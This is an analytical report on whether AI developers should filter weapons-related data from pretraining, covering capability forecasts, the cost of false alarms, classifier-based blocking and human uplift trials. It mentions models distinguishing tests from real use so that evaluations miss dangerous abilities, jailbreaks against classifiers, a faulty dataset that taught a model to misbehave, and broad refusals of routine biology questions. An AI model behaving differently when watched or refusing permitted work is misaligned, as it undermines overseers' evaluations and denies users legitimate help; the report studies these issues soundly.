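Krajewski and colleagues object to two-step methods because errors in the first step carry over into the second, and the direct formula predicted better in their own data. The two groups probably disagree because their data differ. Krajewski and colleagues trained all their models in the same way, so compute explained most of the differences between them. Pimpale and colleagues compared models from many companies, whose methods improved over time, and a release date captures some of that improvement. A developer about to start a run is closer to Krajewski and colleagues' situation, since it knows its own compute and methods. It could reasonably make both forecasts and worry if they disagree.

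### From a score to a probability

A predicted score is a best guess, and the real score will probably be higher or lower. If the errors follow a bell curve, the developer can calculate the chance that the score will reach the threshold:

*p* = 1 − Φ((*T* − *μ*) / *σ*)

*T* is the score that the developer treats as crossing the threshold, and *μ* is the predicted score. *σ* is the standard deviation of the forecast error. On a bell curve, about two thirds of results fall within one standard deviation of the prediction. The fraction is the distance from the prediction to the threshold, measured in standard deviations. Φ, the standard normal distribution function, gives the chance that a result falls below the threshold, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of a result above it.

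Take a predicted score of 60, a threshold of 80 and a standard deviation of 10:

*p* = 1 − Φ((80 − 60) / 10) = 1 − Φ(2) ≈ 1 − 0.977 = 0.023

The run has about a 2.3% chance of crossing. A standard deviation of 10 is close to the errors in the table, but those errors come from general tests, and a forecaster may do worse on a hazard test. A larger standard deviation would raise *p* in this case.

The formula can be applied to forecasts published by Pimpale and colleagues. They predicted that in January 2026 leading models would solve 55% of the tasks in Cybench, a collection of hacking exercises, with simple tools, and 66% with the best tools and instructions that people had developed. If a developer had set its threshold at 80% on this test and used the 9.5-point error from the table, the first forecast would give *p* ≈ 0.4% and the second about 7%. Under a policy of filtering whenever *p*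 exceeds 5%, the developer would have filtered the training data if it used the forecast for the best tools, but not if it used the one for simple tools.

### Gains after the corpus is fixed

Small base models cannot show how much a finished model will gain from post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates these gains using scores for about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. For each level of pretraining compute, it estimates the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed. For models pretrained with 10^24 FLOPs, that score was 83% on an instruction-following test and 54% on difficult maths problems.

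On four of the six tests, a curve fitted to older models also worked for the next group, and close to the expected share of new models scored above it. In maths, newer models kept scoring above the old curve. Zhang and colleagues also found that base models were already near the limit on knowledge tests, but far below it in maths and instruction following.

This is encouraging for forecasting scores on WMDP, which mostly tests knowledge, but less so for forecasting danger. Finding a new software flaw or guiding someone through months of laboratory work is probably more like solving maths problems than recalling facts. If so, forecasts made before training will be least reliable for the abilities that matter most to the thresholds.

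Tools can change a score even when the model stays the same. With the simple tools used by Pimpale and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in a software engineering test. The best public system built on the same model solved 62.2%. Even a much smaller gain can greatly change *p*. In the example above, if better tools later add 10 points that the forecaster left out, the predicted score should have been 70 and the chance of crossing 16% instead of 2.3%.

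The forecaster could add an allowance for future gains, based on how much earlier models improved after pretraining. That would be better than assuming no gains, but the maths results suggest that the allowance will often be too small. Pimpale and colleagues thought their own forecasts might also be too low, because their method did not account for models that use more computing power while they answer.

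### Tests that run out

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a model's cyber ability by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks the model can do. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* described results on tasks such as finding and exploiting a weakness in software. The longest task would take an expert about 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt.

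AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare old and new models. The limit kept the models from doing their best, but without it their success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a task length.

A test is little use for forecasting once models score near its maximum. Two models with very different abilities may both score 98%, so the next model's score could hardly rise even if it were far more dangerous. The bell curve also stops making sense, because scores cannot go above 100%. A developer can write harder tests, but then it has few earlier results to base a trend on. AISI is developing harder tests, including some with active defences.

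### Thresholds without a number

The formula needs a value for *T*, and published safety policies often do not give one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 10% on defining its thresholds numerically. That framework's biological threshold includes helping "an individual with only introductory biology experience" to develop a weapon. The framework lists WMDP's biology questions among its tests but sets no score that would count as crossing the threshold.

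Some developers do not publish all of their test thresholds and results. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, from early 2025, says that the company treats some of those for weapons as sensitive, though it shared its full assessment with outside testers. There are good reasons to withhold these details, since they could guide someone who wanted to misuse the model, but doing so prevents the public from checking a forecast.

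Researchers have tried to derive the missing numbers from the harm a model might cause. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a minimum threshold for cyber, with large uncertainties. The paper found less data for biology and still lacks experts' estimates of how much a model helps at each stage of making a weapon. Until someone provides those estimates, any value of *T* in biology is largely a matter of judgement.

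That judgement greatly affects the result. With a predicted score of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, a threshold of 75 gives *p* ≈ 6.7%, while a threshold of 85 gives 0.6%. Two experts who agree on the model's future score but set different thresholds could therefore give chances of crossing that differ by a factor of ten.

A developer has a reason to prefer a low forecast. A high one commits it to filtering, at cost *K*, while much of the harm from a missed crossing would fall on other people. The developer could get a low forecast through its choice of assumptions. With the Cybench predictions, assuming simple tools and a threshold of 85% gives a probability below 0.1%, while assuming the best tools and a threshold of 75% gives 17%. Neither set of assumptions is obviously dishonest, so it would be sensible for a developer to settle them in writing before it sees the forecast, or to have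 someone outside the company choose them.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Cyber ability has repeatedly grown faster than it first appeared to. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. In a year, tasks would become 2.8 times as long at the first rate and 5.9 times as long at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either rate predicted.

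The February estimate had seemed fairly solid because the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model AISI left out. This check can show whether a trend depends too heavily on one past result, but not whether the next model will follow the trend. AISI did not present the curve as a prediction, and it says that no one can determine from its evidence when AI will reach a particular threshold.

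A new version of the same model can also overturn an estimate. AISI received a later snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview after publishing its first results for the model. The later snapshot completed both of AISI's simulated attacks on small company networks, succeeding in 6 of 10 attempts on one and 3 of 10 on the other, which no model had solved before.

People who forecast AI progress have also tended to guess too low. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports on a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in November and December 2025. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

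This example is weaker than it looks because, as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them. But the same error appears in a larger collection of forecasts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored predictions that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions. Both the subject experts and the superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had underestimated AI progress.

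Forecasts were even further off in biology. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters when AI would match the best of several teams of virologists on a test about fixing problems in laboratory experiments. Most thought it would happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

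More recent forecasts may have the same problem. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the longest software tasks that models can complete 80% of the time to grow from 1.5 hours in the spring to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from data on the same kind of tasks by METR, a research non-profit. If that rate continued, the figure would exceed five hours by the end of the year, though neither projection can be checked until then.

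Forecasters have also overestimated what people can do with a model, so raising every forecast would not be a reliable correction. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compared predictions with the result of a trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. Some had only the internet, while others could also use language models from mid-2025.

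The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the group with language models to finish the three main tasks. The real figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Virologists were the furthest off, with a median forecast of 40% for the group with language models. Superforecasters were closer, with a median of 16% for that group, but still expected the models to help.

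So forecasters expected high scores on a virology test too late, and expected models to make novices successful in a laboratory too early. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds concern the second kind of result. If a developer sets *T* as a test score without checking how that score relates to help in practice, its forecast could predict the score accurately but greatly overestimate the danger. The models in the trial are now old, so the gap between scores and practical help may have narrowed, but it shows why predicting a score isn't enough. Test scores are more closely connected to practical help in cyber, because a model can carry out much of an attack itself, though AISI's simulated networks were small and undefended.

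### The forecast before Claude Opus 4

Among developers, Anthropic has made the best-known public forecast of a crossing. In its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it wrote of "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards". ASL-3, or AI Safety Level 3, was its name for the stronger protections tied to the CBRN-3 threshold.

The forecast came from tests on the existing model. In one study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave novices some help planning how to acquire a biological weapon, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Some experts who tested the model thought it failed too often to be useful for a whole project, while others saw clear improvements in parts of it.

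People who used Claude Opus 4 in a planning exercise did 2.53 times as well as those without it, according to *AI and Biological Risk*, a forecast by an independent writer. Although this was well short of the fivefold improvement that Anthropic had set as a sign of significant risk, the company could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Claude Opus 4 did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on several related tests, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it behaved differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic noted that as models come closer to a threshold, it takes longer to determine which side they are on.

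Anthropic explained that its policy required the stronger protections if a model had reached a threshold or if the company had not established that the model was far enough below it. Under such a rule, a forecast only has to give the company enough warning to prepare, as this one did, and does not have to be precise.

The forecast would have been much less useful as a guide to filtering. "Substantial" could mean 20% or 70%, and a developer with a trigger between those numbers would not know whether to filter. The forecast also referred to "our next model", but Anthropic then tested two, Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. A developer relying on the forecast might have filtered the training data for both, though only Claude Opus 4 came near the threshold.

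In April 2025, OpenAI similarly wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats and that it expected them to cross the threshold soon, as quoted in *AI and Biological Risk*. This forecast also lacked a number and a date. *AI and Biological Risk* does give dates, with median estimates of late 2025 for models that can substantially help novices and late 2026 for models that can help experts develop new threats. These forecasts cover leading models in general, so a developer could not decide from them alone whether to filter a particular run.

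No developer appears to have published a numerical probability that a planned run would cross a threshold and then scored it against the result, though some may keep such forecasts internally. A common scoring method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a crossing as 1 and no crossing as 0. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast would score 0.01 if the model stayed below the threshold and 0.81 if it crossed. This is easy to calculate when the outcome is clear, but Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether it had crossed the relevant threshold. Even with clear outcomes, a company that trains two or three frontier models a year would need many years to show that its 10% forecasts come true about one time in ten.

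## What a false alarm costs

If a developer's 10% forecasts are accurate, filtering every run with that forecast means filtering about nine harmless runs for each dangerous one. Those nine false alarms matter little if the filtering cost, *K*, is only some extra computing and weaker answers to occasional questions about viruses, but they matter a great deal if it includes a delayed vaccine.

### What a developer gives up

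Computing is the easiest part of *K* to price. O'Brien and colleagues' filter used 0.83% as much computing as the training run, and that share shrinks as models grow. For a frontier model that needs 100 times as much computing per token, the share would be about 0.008%, or roughly $40,000 of a $500 million run. A developer would probably also want a better classifier, staff to check what it removes, and small trial models to test the filter. Even if these made filtering 100 times as expensive, it would add less than 1% to the cost of the run.

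The loss of skill in neighbouring subjects could be much larger. Virologists, toxicologists and vaccine researchers work with the same organisms and substances as someone building a weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the parts of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. Filtering out papers on growing pathogens or purifying venom would remove some of the knowledge a model needs to help with such work.

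People who defend computer networks would have a similar problem, because repairing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of online posts, O'Brien thought it might be hard to filter out offensive cyber knowledge without harming ordinary software engineering. He had expected the same difficulty in biology, but his results there were better than he feared.

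A model that is worse at biology earns less and contributes less to research. Adding these two losses would count some of the damage twice, because drug companies pay for a model partly to speed up their research. The developer's loss can also differ from everyone else's. If a toxicologist switches to a rival's unfiltered model, the developer loses a customer but toxicology loses very little. If no rival has a comparable model, patients may wait longer for a drug, and most of that loss never appears in the developer's accounts.

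Anthropic has a good deal of money at stake. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, the company has built its own lab and reportedly bought the start-up Coefficient Bio for about 400 million dollars in stock. Its head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, sees the field as by far its biggest opportunity to benefit the world. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) also announced 10,000 subscriptions for scientists, free or discounted for a year, so revenue would be a poor measure of what those users would lose from a false alarm.

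How long the loss lasts depends on the next model. If the developer replaces the filtered model after eight months with one trained on the full corpus, biologists go without the better help for those eight months. But a developer that filtered one run because it looked dangerous will probably filter the next one too, since newer models are usually more capable and *p* tends to rise. Under default filtering, every successor is filtered as well, so the loss continues. The developer could still end the loss early by training the filtered model further on the withheld documents, if it is satisfied that doing so is safe.

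### Losses that exam questions miss

The filtering studies found little or no loss on general tests, but their models were too weak to have the skills that specialists would miss most. *K* may therefore be larger than these results suggest.

Frontier models do have skills in laboratory biology. One test measures how well they can help with virology experiments that have gone wrong, and human experts score 22.1% on it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%, according to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It also beat the human baseline on four sets of laboratory tasks, including interpreting figures and working with DNA sequences. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model from 2025, fell short of the baseline on all four. Anthropic reports that its models went from below the level of world-class experts on the virology test to comfortably above that level within a year.

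A 6.9-billion-parameter model that answers 45% of school and university questions correctly probably has almost none of this ability, whether or not its training data was filtered. Comparing filtered and unfiltered models of this kind therefore cannot show how much of the ability a frontier model would lose.

Averages can also hide a loss. If a filter lowered the score in one of MMLU's 57 subjects by 30 points, an equally weighted average would fall by only about half a point. Chen and colleagues partly avoided this by scoring chemistry and biology separately. Those scores held up at the team's chosen cut-off, but fell most when the team filtered too aggressively.

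Exam questions also tend to cover facts that many textbooks repeat, so a model can still learn those facts after a filter deletes some of the documents. A specialist who asks why a cell culture keeps dying may need a detail that appears in only a few papers. If those papers are about a dangerous virus, the filter will probably remove all of them.

However, specialists may be able to make up for some of the loss themselves. They usually have the relevant papers and can include them with a question, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were good at using information provided this way. Rathi and Radford also found that a strict filter did less harm to larger models. So the loss at frontier scale could be modest, but nobody has published a test of it with expert users.

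Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) suggests why. Stella Biderman, who worked on the study with O'Brien, told the magazine that academic and non-profit groups rarely do this kind of research because it is expensive and slow. She said companies have the resources but reveal little about pretraining, partly to protect themselves from competitors and partly because of copyright risks.

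### Wei's case and O'Brien's questions

In a 2026 post on X, Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained why the company had decided against filtering out data on chemical and biological weapons. He acknowledged that filtering is attractive because a model that knows nothing about weapons is no use to an attacker, even one who tricks it into answering or steals its weights.

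However, Wei wrote that removing only material directly related to these weapons had a fairly small effect on what the models could do. Removing more had mixed results. Anthropic could have made more progress with more research, but he thought it would probably have had to remove a very broad range of biology and chemistry, making its models much less useful for science. He was not sure the reduction in risk would be worth it.

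Wei also expected filtering to work less well as models use tools to do their own research and rely less on what they learned in training. Anthropic had tried to filter for this too, but had not gained enough assurance against misuse. Wei preferred the company's Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI models that check questions and answers, because Anthropic can update them when someone finds a new way around them. He thought filtering might make more sense for papers on how to keep AI systems under control, or for other subjects where harmful and useful knowledge overlap less.

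Kyle O'Brien welcomed the account but wanted to see the evidence. He asked how much harmless knowledge Anthropic's models had lost for each reduction in dangerous knowledge, and whether the company had used a simple list of blocked terms or a multi-stage filter. He also asked whether it had tested the models with textbook questions or with longer tasks designed by experts, and whether it had run all of these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

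O'Brien's questions about replacement data are the most directly relevant to *K*. He said that in his own experiments, replacing the deleted documents with harmless biology had prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge. If Anthropic did not replace the documents it deleted, its results could overstate how much harmless knowledge a model has to lose through filtering.

O'Brien also doubted that many users would notice the loss. Perhaps only a fairly small group of scientists needs advanced virology. If so, a developer could give nearly everyone a filtered model and reserve a fuller one for registered specialists.

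Neither Wei nor O'Brien has enough evidence to settle the matter. Wei could draw on experiments at a frontier company, but he gave no figures, and some of his argument is prediction. Anthropic has a commercial interest in models that are good at biology, which makes it more important to see the figures. O'Brien has published his methods and results, but for a model far smaller than frontier models. He wants to measure how the effects of filtering change with model size, but says a shortage of computing power has held this work back.

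Their findings conflict less than they seem to. The filter that Chen and colleagues tested at Anthropic lowered a hazard score by 2.9 points, a third of the model's advantage over guessing. One researcher could call that reduction promising and another could call it fairly small. O'Brien pointed out a sharper conflict in 2025, writing that his results and Anthropic's were hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI.

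Two of Wei's arguments are also in tension. If a model with a search tool can recover what an attacker needs, it can probably recover much of what a vaccine researcher needs. A filter would then prevent little harm, but it would also do little to hinder research. Filtering could hinder scientists without stopping attackers only if tools helped attackers more than scientists. This is possible, because an attacker may need only a few documents while a scientist benefits from broad background knowledge, but Wei did not argue this in the post.

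### The unconfirmed filter on Claude Opus 4

In an online discussion of Wei's post, one participant claimed that Anthropic had removed some weapons-related data from Claude Opus 4's training corpus to keep the model below the CBRN-3 threshold, but that the model did not end up clearly below it. The participant also said that Anthropic then looked into filtering for more capable models and concluded that it would have to remove too much biology and chemistry.

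Anthropic does not appear to have confirmed this. It says it used "several data cleaning and filtering methods" on the training data for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, including deduplication and classification, but "classification" could equally mean searching for weapons data or for spam. Anthropic did not list a pretraining filter among Claude Opus 4's protections against misuse. Its February 2026 risk report does not list one either, though the company withheld one item on the report's list for reasons of public safety.

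The test results are consistent with the claim but are only weak evidence for it. In the weapons-planning exercise, Claude Opus 4 produced a 2.53-fold improvement, below the risk report's threshold of 2.8 and short of the fivefold improvement that would have signalled significant risk. A partial filter might have kept the model just under 2.8, but an unfiltered model could have produced the same result. If the claim is true, Anthropic incurred *K* and still had to put its strongest protections on the finished model.

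### Blocking questions instead

Leaving hazard data in the corpus can also burden harmless users, because the developer may then block their questions once the model is in use. *K* should therefore be the burden that filtering places on harmless users, minus the burden of any blocking that filtering makes unnecessary.

The second burden can be heavy. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions to Claude Fable 5 when it launched the model in June 2026. A classifier checks each request, and if it detects a restricted subject, a less capable Claude model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports results from two independent testers. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Artificial Analysis used a broader set of tasks and recorded a fallback on about 8% of them, mostly on science questions.

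NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected users' complaints, including one from Derya Unutmaz, a doctor who had apparently asked for the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research and got no answer. According to the block notice itself, the safeguards were "intentionally broad right now" and might flag safe, routine work.

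In *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist complains that restrictions like those at Fable 5's launch would stop people from asking about their own health or their undergraduate coursework. The biologist argues that Anthropic has not shown that frontier models enable mass murder more than other technologies do, and that fear of such models could delay new treatments. But the biologist also argues that progress in biology is limited by slow experiments, which reasoning cannot replace. If that is right, losing some of a model's help with biology would delay treatments less than the biologist fears.

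Anthropic had expected the frustration. Its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give an attacker abilities unavailable anywhere else, and it pointed out that skilled attackers can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. It chose to block many harmless questions rather than risk a catastrophe. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology. In September 2026 the American radio station WDBO reported that Anthropic had found unnamed actors trying to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, though Business Standard notes that these findings met with some scepticism.

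In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses, and in its own tests biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Patients, students and doctors should benefit most. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, so Anthropic does not recommend the model for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* also tells users to expect high fallback rates on routine cybersecurity tasks. The classifiers check files and search results too, so text the user never typed can trigger a fallback.

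Filtering training data and blocking requests with a classifier burden different people. Filtering would hardly affect the answer to a question about caterpillars, but it would weaken the model for every virologist, including those the developer trusts. A broad classifier blocks both students and virologists, but the developer can retrain it in weeks and exempt people it has vetted. By February 2026, Anthropic allowed one life-sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people also had them, not counting users of its product for the US government. The classifier already keeps virologists without an exemption from using the model's knowledge of their subject, so filtering adds little to their loss.

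Avoiding the burden of blocking is a benefit of filtering only if the developer would otherwise have blocked requests. A false alarm concerns a run that would have stayed below the threshold, whereas Anthropic says Fable 5 could give attackers substantial help. If the developer could tell that the unfiltered model was harmless, it would have no reason to block anything, and *K* would be the full cost of filtering. But developers often cannot tell, and Anthropic could not with Claude Opus 4. It aimed that model's classifiers only at biological weapons at first and expected them to stop legitimate requests only in a narrow range of traffic, so the burden was much lighter than with Fable 5.

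### Putting a number on *K*

A developer could estimate the cost of a false alarm with this formula:

*K* = *C* + *m* × Σ *n* × (*f* − *q* × *b*)

*C* is the cost of building, checking and running the filter, and *m* is the number of months until a later model or further training repairs the loss. Σ means adding up the results of the calculation in brackets for every group of users. For each group, *n* is the number of users, *f* is what filtering costs one user per month, and *b* is what blocking would cost one user per month. *q* is how much filtering lowers the chance that the developer will block questions. If that chance is 60% for the unfiltered model and 35% for the filtered one, *q* is 0.25.

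The figures in this example are invented. A developer is considering a biology filter that would cost $3 million, and the developer expects a new model to repair the loss after eight months.

| Group of users (invented figures) | Number | Monthly loss per user from filtering | Monthly loss per user from blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists in pathogens and toxins | 20,000 | $300 | $250 |
| Other biologists and clinicians | 500,000 | $4 | $20 |
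| Students and members of the public | 20 million | $0 | $0.10 |

Filtering costs the specialists 6 million dollars a month and the other biologists and clinicians 2 million, a total of 8 million. Blocking would cost the three groups 5 million, 10 million and 2 million, a total of 17 million. If filtering does not change the chance of blocking, *q* is 0, and the false alarm costs:

*K* = 3 + 8 × 8 = 67 million dollars

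If *q* is 0.25, half of that cost disappears:

*K* = 3 + 8 × (8 − 0.25 × 17) = 33 million dollars

At *q* = 0.5, *K* is about −1 million dollars, which means harmless users would be slightly better off with the filter, even though the run was never going to be dangerous. The formula somewhat overstates *K* when the developer both filters and blocks, because it double-counts the help that specialists lose.

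The specialists' figures are the most uncertain. If a frontier model is worth ten times as much to them, their losses rise to 3,000 dollars a month under filtering and 2,500 under blocking. With *q* at 0.25, *K* then rises from 33 million to 375 million dollars. A developer could not come close to estimating the specialists' losses from the multiple-choice scores of small models.

To help estimate *b*, the developer could use its own fallbacks, which send questions to a weaker model. It could put a sample of these questions to both models and ask specialists to rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them. To estimate *f*, it could repeat the exercise with a filtered and an unfiltered model of the largest size it can afford to train twice, and let the specialists use their own papers and a search tool. For *q*, it would have to decide before the run which test results would lead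 it to block questions on each version of the model.

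## What an unfiltered model that crosses the threshold costs

When a developer leaves a corpus unfiltered and the model then crosses the threshold, the developer first bears the expense of extra safeguards, a delay or even a second training run. The avoidable loss, *L*, is the part of the harm remaining after these measures that a filter would have prevented.

### From a worrying test to a release

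Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests before release could miss a dangerous ability. The developer would then release the model with its ordinary protections.

If the tests suggest that a model may be dangerous, developers usually add safeguards. Several companies did this in 2025, when they could not rule out that a new model would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic used classifiers to block dangerous answers, and more powerful ones to search afterwards for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Claude Mythos Preview probably crossed the threshold for helping novices make known weapons, according to *CB Threat Models*, an online summary. For that model, Anthropic used more robust classifiers, controls on who could be exempt from them, rewards for finding weaknesses, and measures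 against theft of the weights.

A developer whose safeguards are not ready has to hold the model back and loses revenue while customers wait. A more drastic response is to retrain the model. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's review of Anthropic's August report, describes a partial case. Anthropic wanted an early version of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 only to learn to report misbehaviour, but a faulty dataset taught it to misbehave. The company went back to a point before it had introduced the dataset and retrained from there.

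A developer that wants to remove hazard data has no such point to return to and would have to repeat most of the run. *L* includes only harm, so it leaves out this expense. But if a filter would have kept the model below the threshold, the delay and retraining should also be counted among the consequences of a missed crossing.

### Multiplying out the harm

*L* is the product of four factors:

*L* = *a* × *u* × *H* × *s*

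The variable *a* is the chance that someone seriously attempts an attack while the model is in use, and *u* is how much the model raises the attempt's chance of success, given the developer's other safeguards. *H* is the harm a successful attack would do, and *s* is the share of the added harm that a filter would have prevented.

Only the added chance of success counts, because some attackers would succeed without the model. It depends on both the safeguards and the model's abilities:

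*u* = *r* × *v*

Here *r* is the chance that attackers get past the safeguards, and *v* is how much the model's unrestricted help would raise their chance of success.

In a passage of its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that thezvi quotes, Anthropic estimates that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. The event itself would therefore cost tens of trillions. The example below uses $20 trillion as a rough figure for the harm, and all its other figures are invented.

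A developer keeps a model on its own servers for eight months. There is a 10% chance of a serious attempt in that time. The attackers would have a 1% chance of success without the model and 3% with its unrestricted help, so *v* is 2 percentage points. They have a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards, which makes *u* 0.2 points. A filter would have prevented 30% of the added harm:

*L* = 0.10 × 0.002 × $20 trillion × 0.30 = $1.2 billion

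Doubling any factor doubles the result, so the factor with the widest range of plausible values matters most. The table changes one factor at a time and holds the others fixed.

| Factor (invented ranges) | Low value | High value | *L* at low value | *L* at high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious attempt, *a* | 1% | 30% | $120 million | $3.6 billion |
| Added chance of success, *u* | 0.001 points | 10 points | $6 million | $60 billion |
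| Harm, *H* | $2 trillion | $200 trillion | $120 million | $12 billion |
| Share a filter prevents, *s* | 5% | 60% | $200 million | $2.4 billion |

The added chance of success affects *L* most, changing it by a factor of 10,000, because it depends on both how much the model would help and how well its safeguards work, and both are uncertain. The low estimate assumes excellent safeguards on a model that would hardly help anyway, while the high estimate assumes a very helpful model with no safeguards. The size of the harm has the second-largest effect, and an average is unreliable for a harm this large and poorly known.

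Multiplying the factors also treats them as independent, which they may not be. As thezvi points out, people are more likely to attempt something if they think it could work. In the example, the chance of a successful attack is 0.1% without the model and 0.12% with it. If the model also raised the chance of an attempt from 10% to 15%, the chance of a successful attack with the model would be 0.18%, and the model would add four times as much risk.

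### How much models help novices

The best public evidence on practical help is the Active Site laboratory trial with 153 novices. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use language models as well (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The mid-2025 models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial provides evidence about *v*, the effect of unrestricted help.

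The participants had 39 four-hour sessions and no guidance from staff. They had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy. The assessors did not know which group had submitted each sample.

Five people succeeded with only the internet (6.6%) and four with language models (5.2%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% with only the internet and 40.4% with language models.

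After seeing the main result, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The effect may therefore be anything from a reduction of about a quarter in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they finished about six days sooner. They were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

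A ratio such as 1.4 must be converted to percentage points before it can be used in the formula for *L*. For a project that novices complete 6.6% of the time, a ratio of 1.42 adds 2.8 points. The upper limit of 2.62 adds 10.7 points, and the lower limit subtracts 1.7. If novices complete the project only 0.1% of the time, 1.42 adds just 0.04 points. A real attacker would probably start from a much lower chance than the trial's participants, who did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. thezvi also worries less about a small ratio than about a model that lets people do something they could not have done at all, which this trial was not designed to detect.

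The benefit was much larger in a study of work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background worked on written questions over two months, alternating between using language models and working without them. Another 47 people, who had studied science or engineering and could program, each did the coding tasks either with language models or without them.

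Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, the novices with models did better than experts without them. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices did with them, so the novices were not using them as well as they could have. The study has weaknesses, including the small group for the written tasks and a few participants who found some of the questions online. These could have affected the size of the benefit, but they probably do not explain all of it.

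Both studies used models from the same period, such as OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer models cannot explain the difference, which probably comes from the tasks. A novice can copy a correct answer from a screen, but has to learn by practice how to keep cells alive. Since a biological attack requires both kinds of work, the laboratory result is the better guide to *v* for novices. But Hong and colleagues caution against using it to estimate the worst that current models could do.

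Neither study covers skilled groups with money and equipment. In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 stated that Mythos 5 could significantly help such groups without safeguards. Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel weapons, partly because its strategic judgement was poor. thezvi objects that a group stuck on a single technical problem might need only one good answer. If so, we may learn little from the novice studies about the people most likely to carry a project through.

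### How often people try

Developers have found people using their models for worrying biological work. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) says the report includes five cases that could have supported the development of biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses. *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (Capital FM, 2026) reports that Google found someone asking Gemini for a complete guide to making weaponised biological agents.

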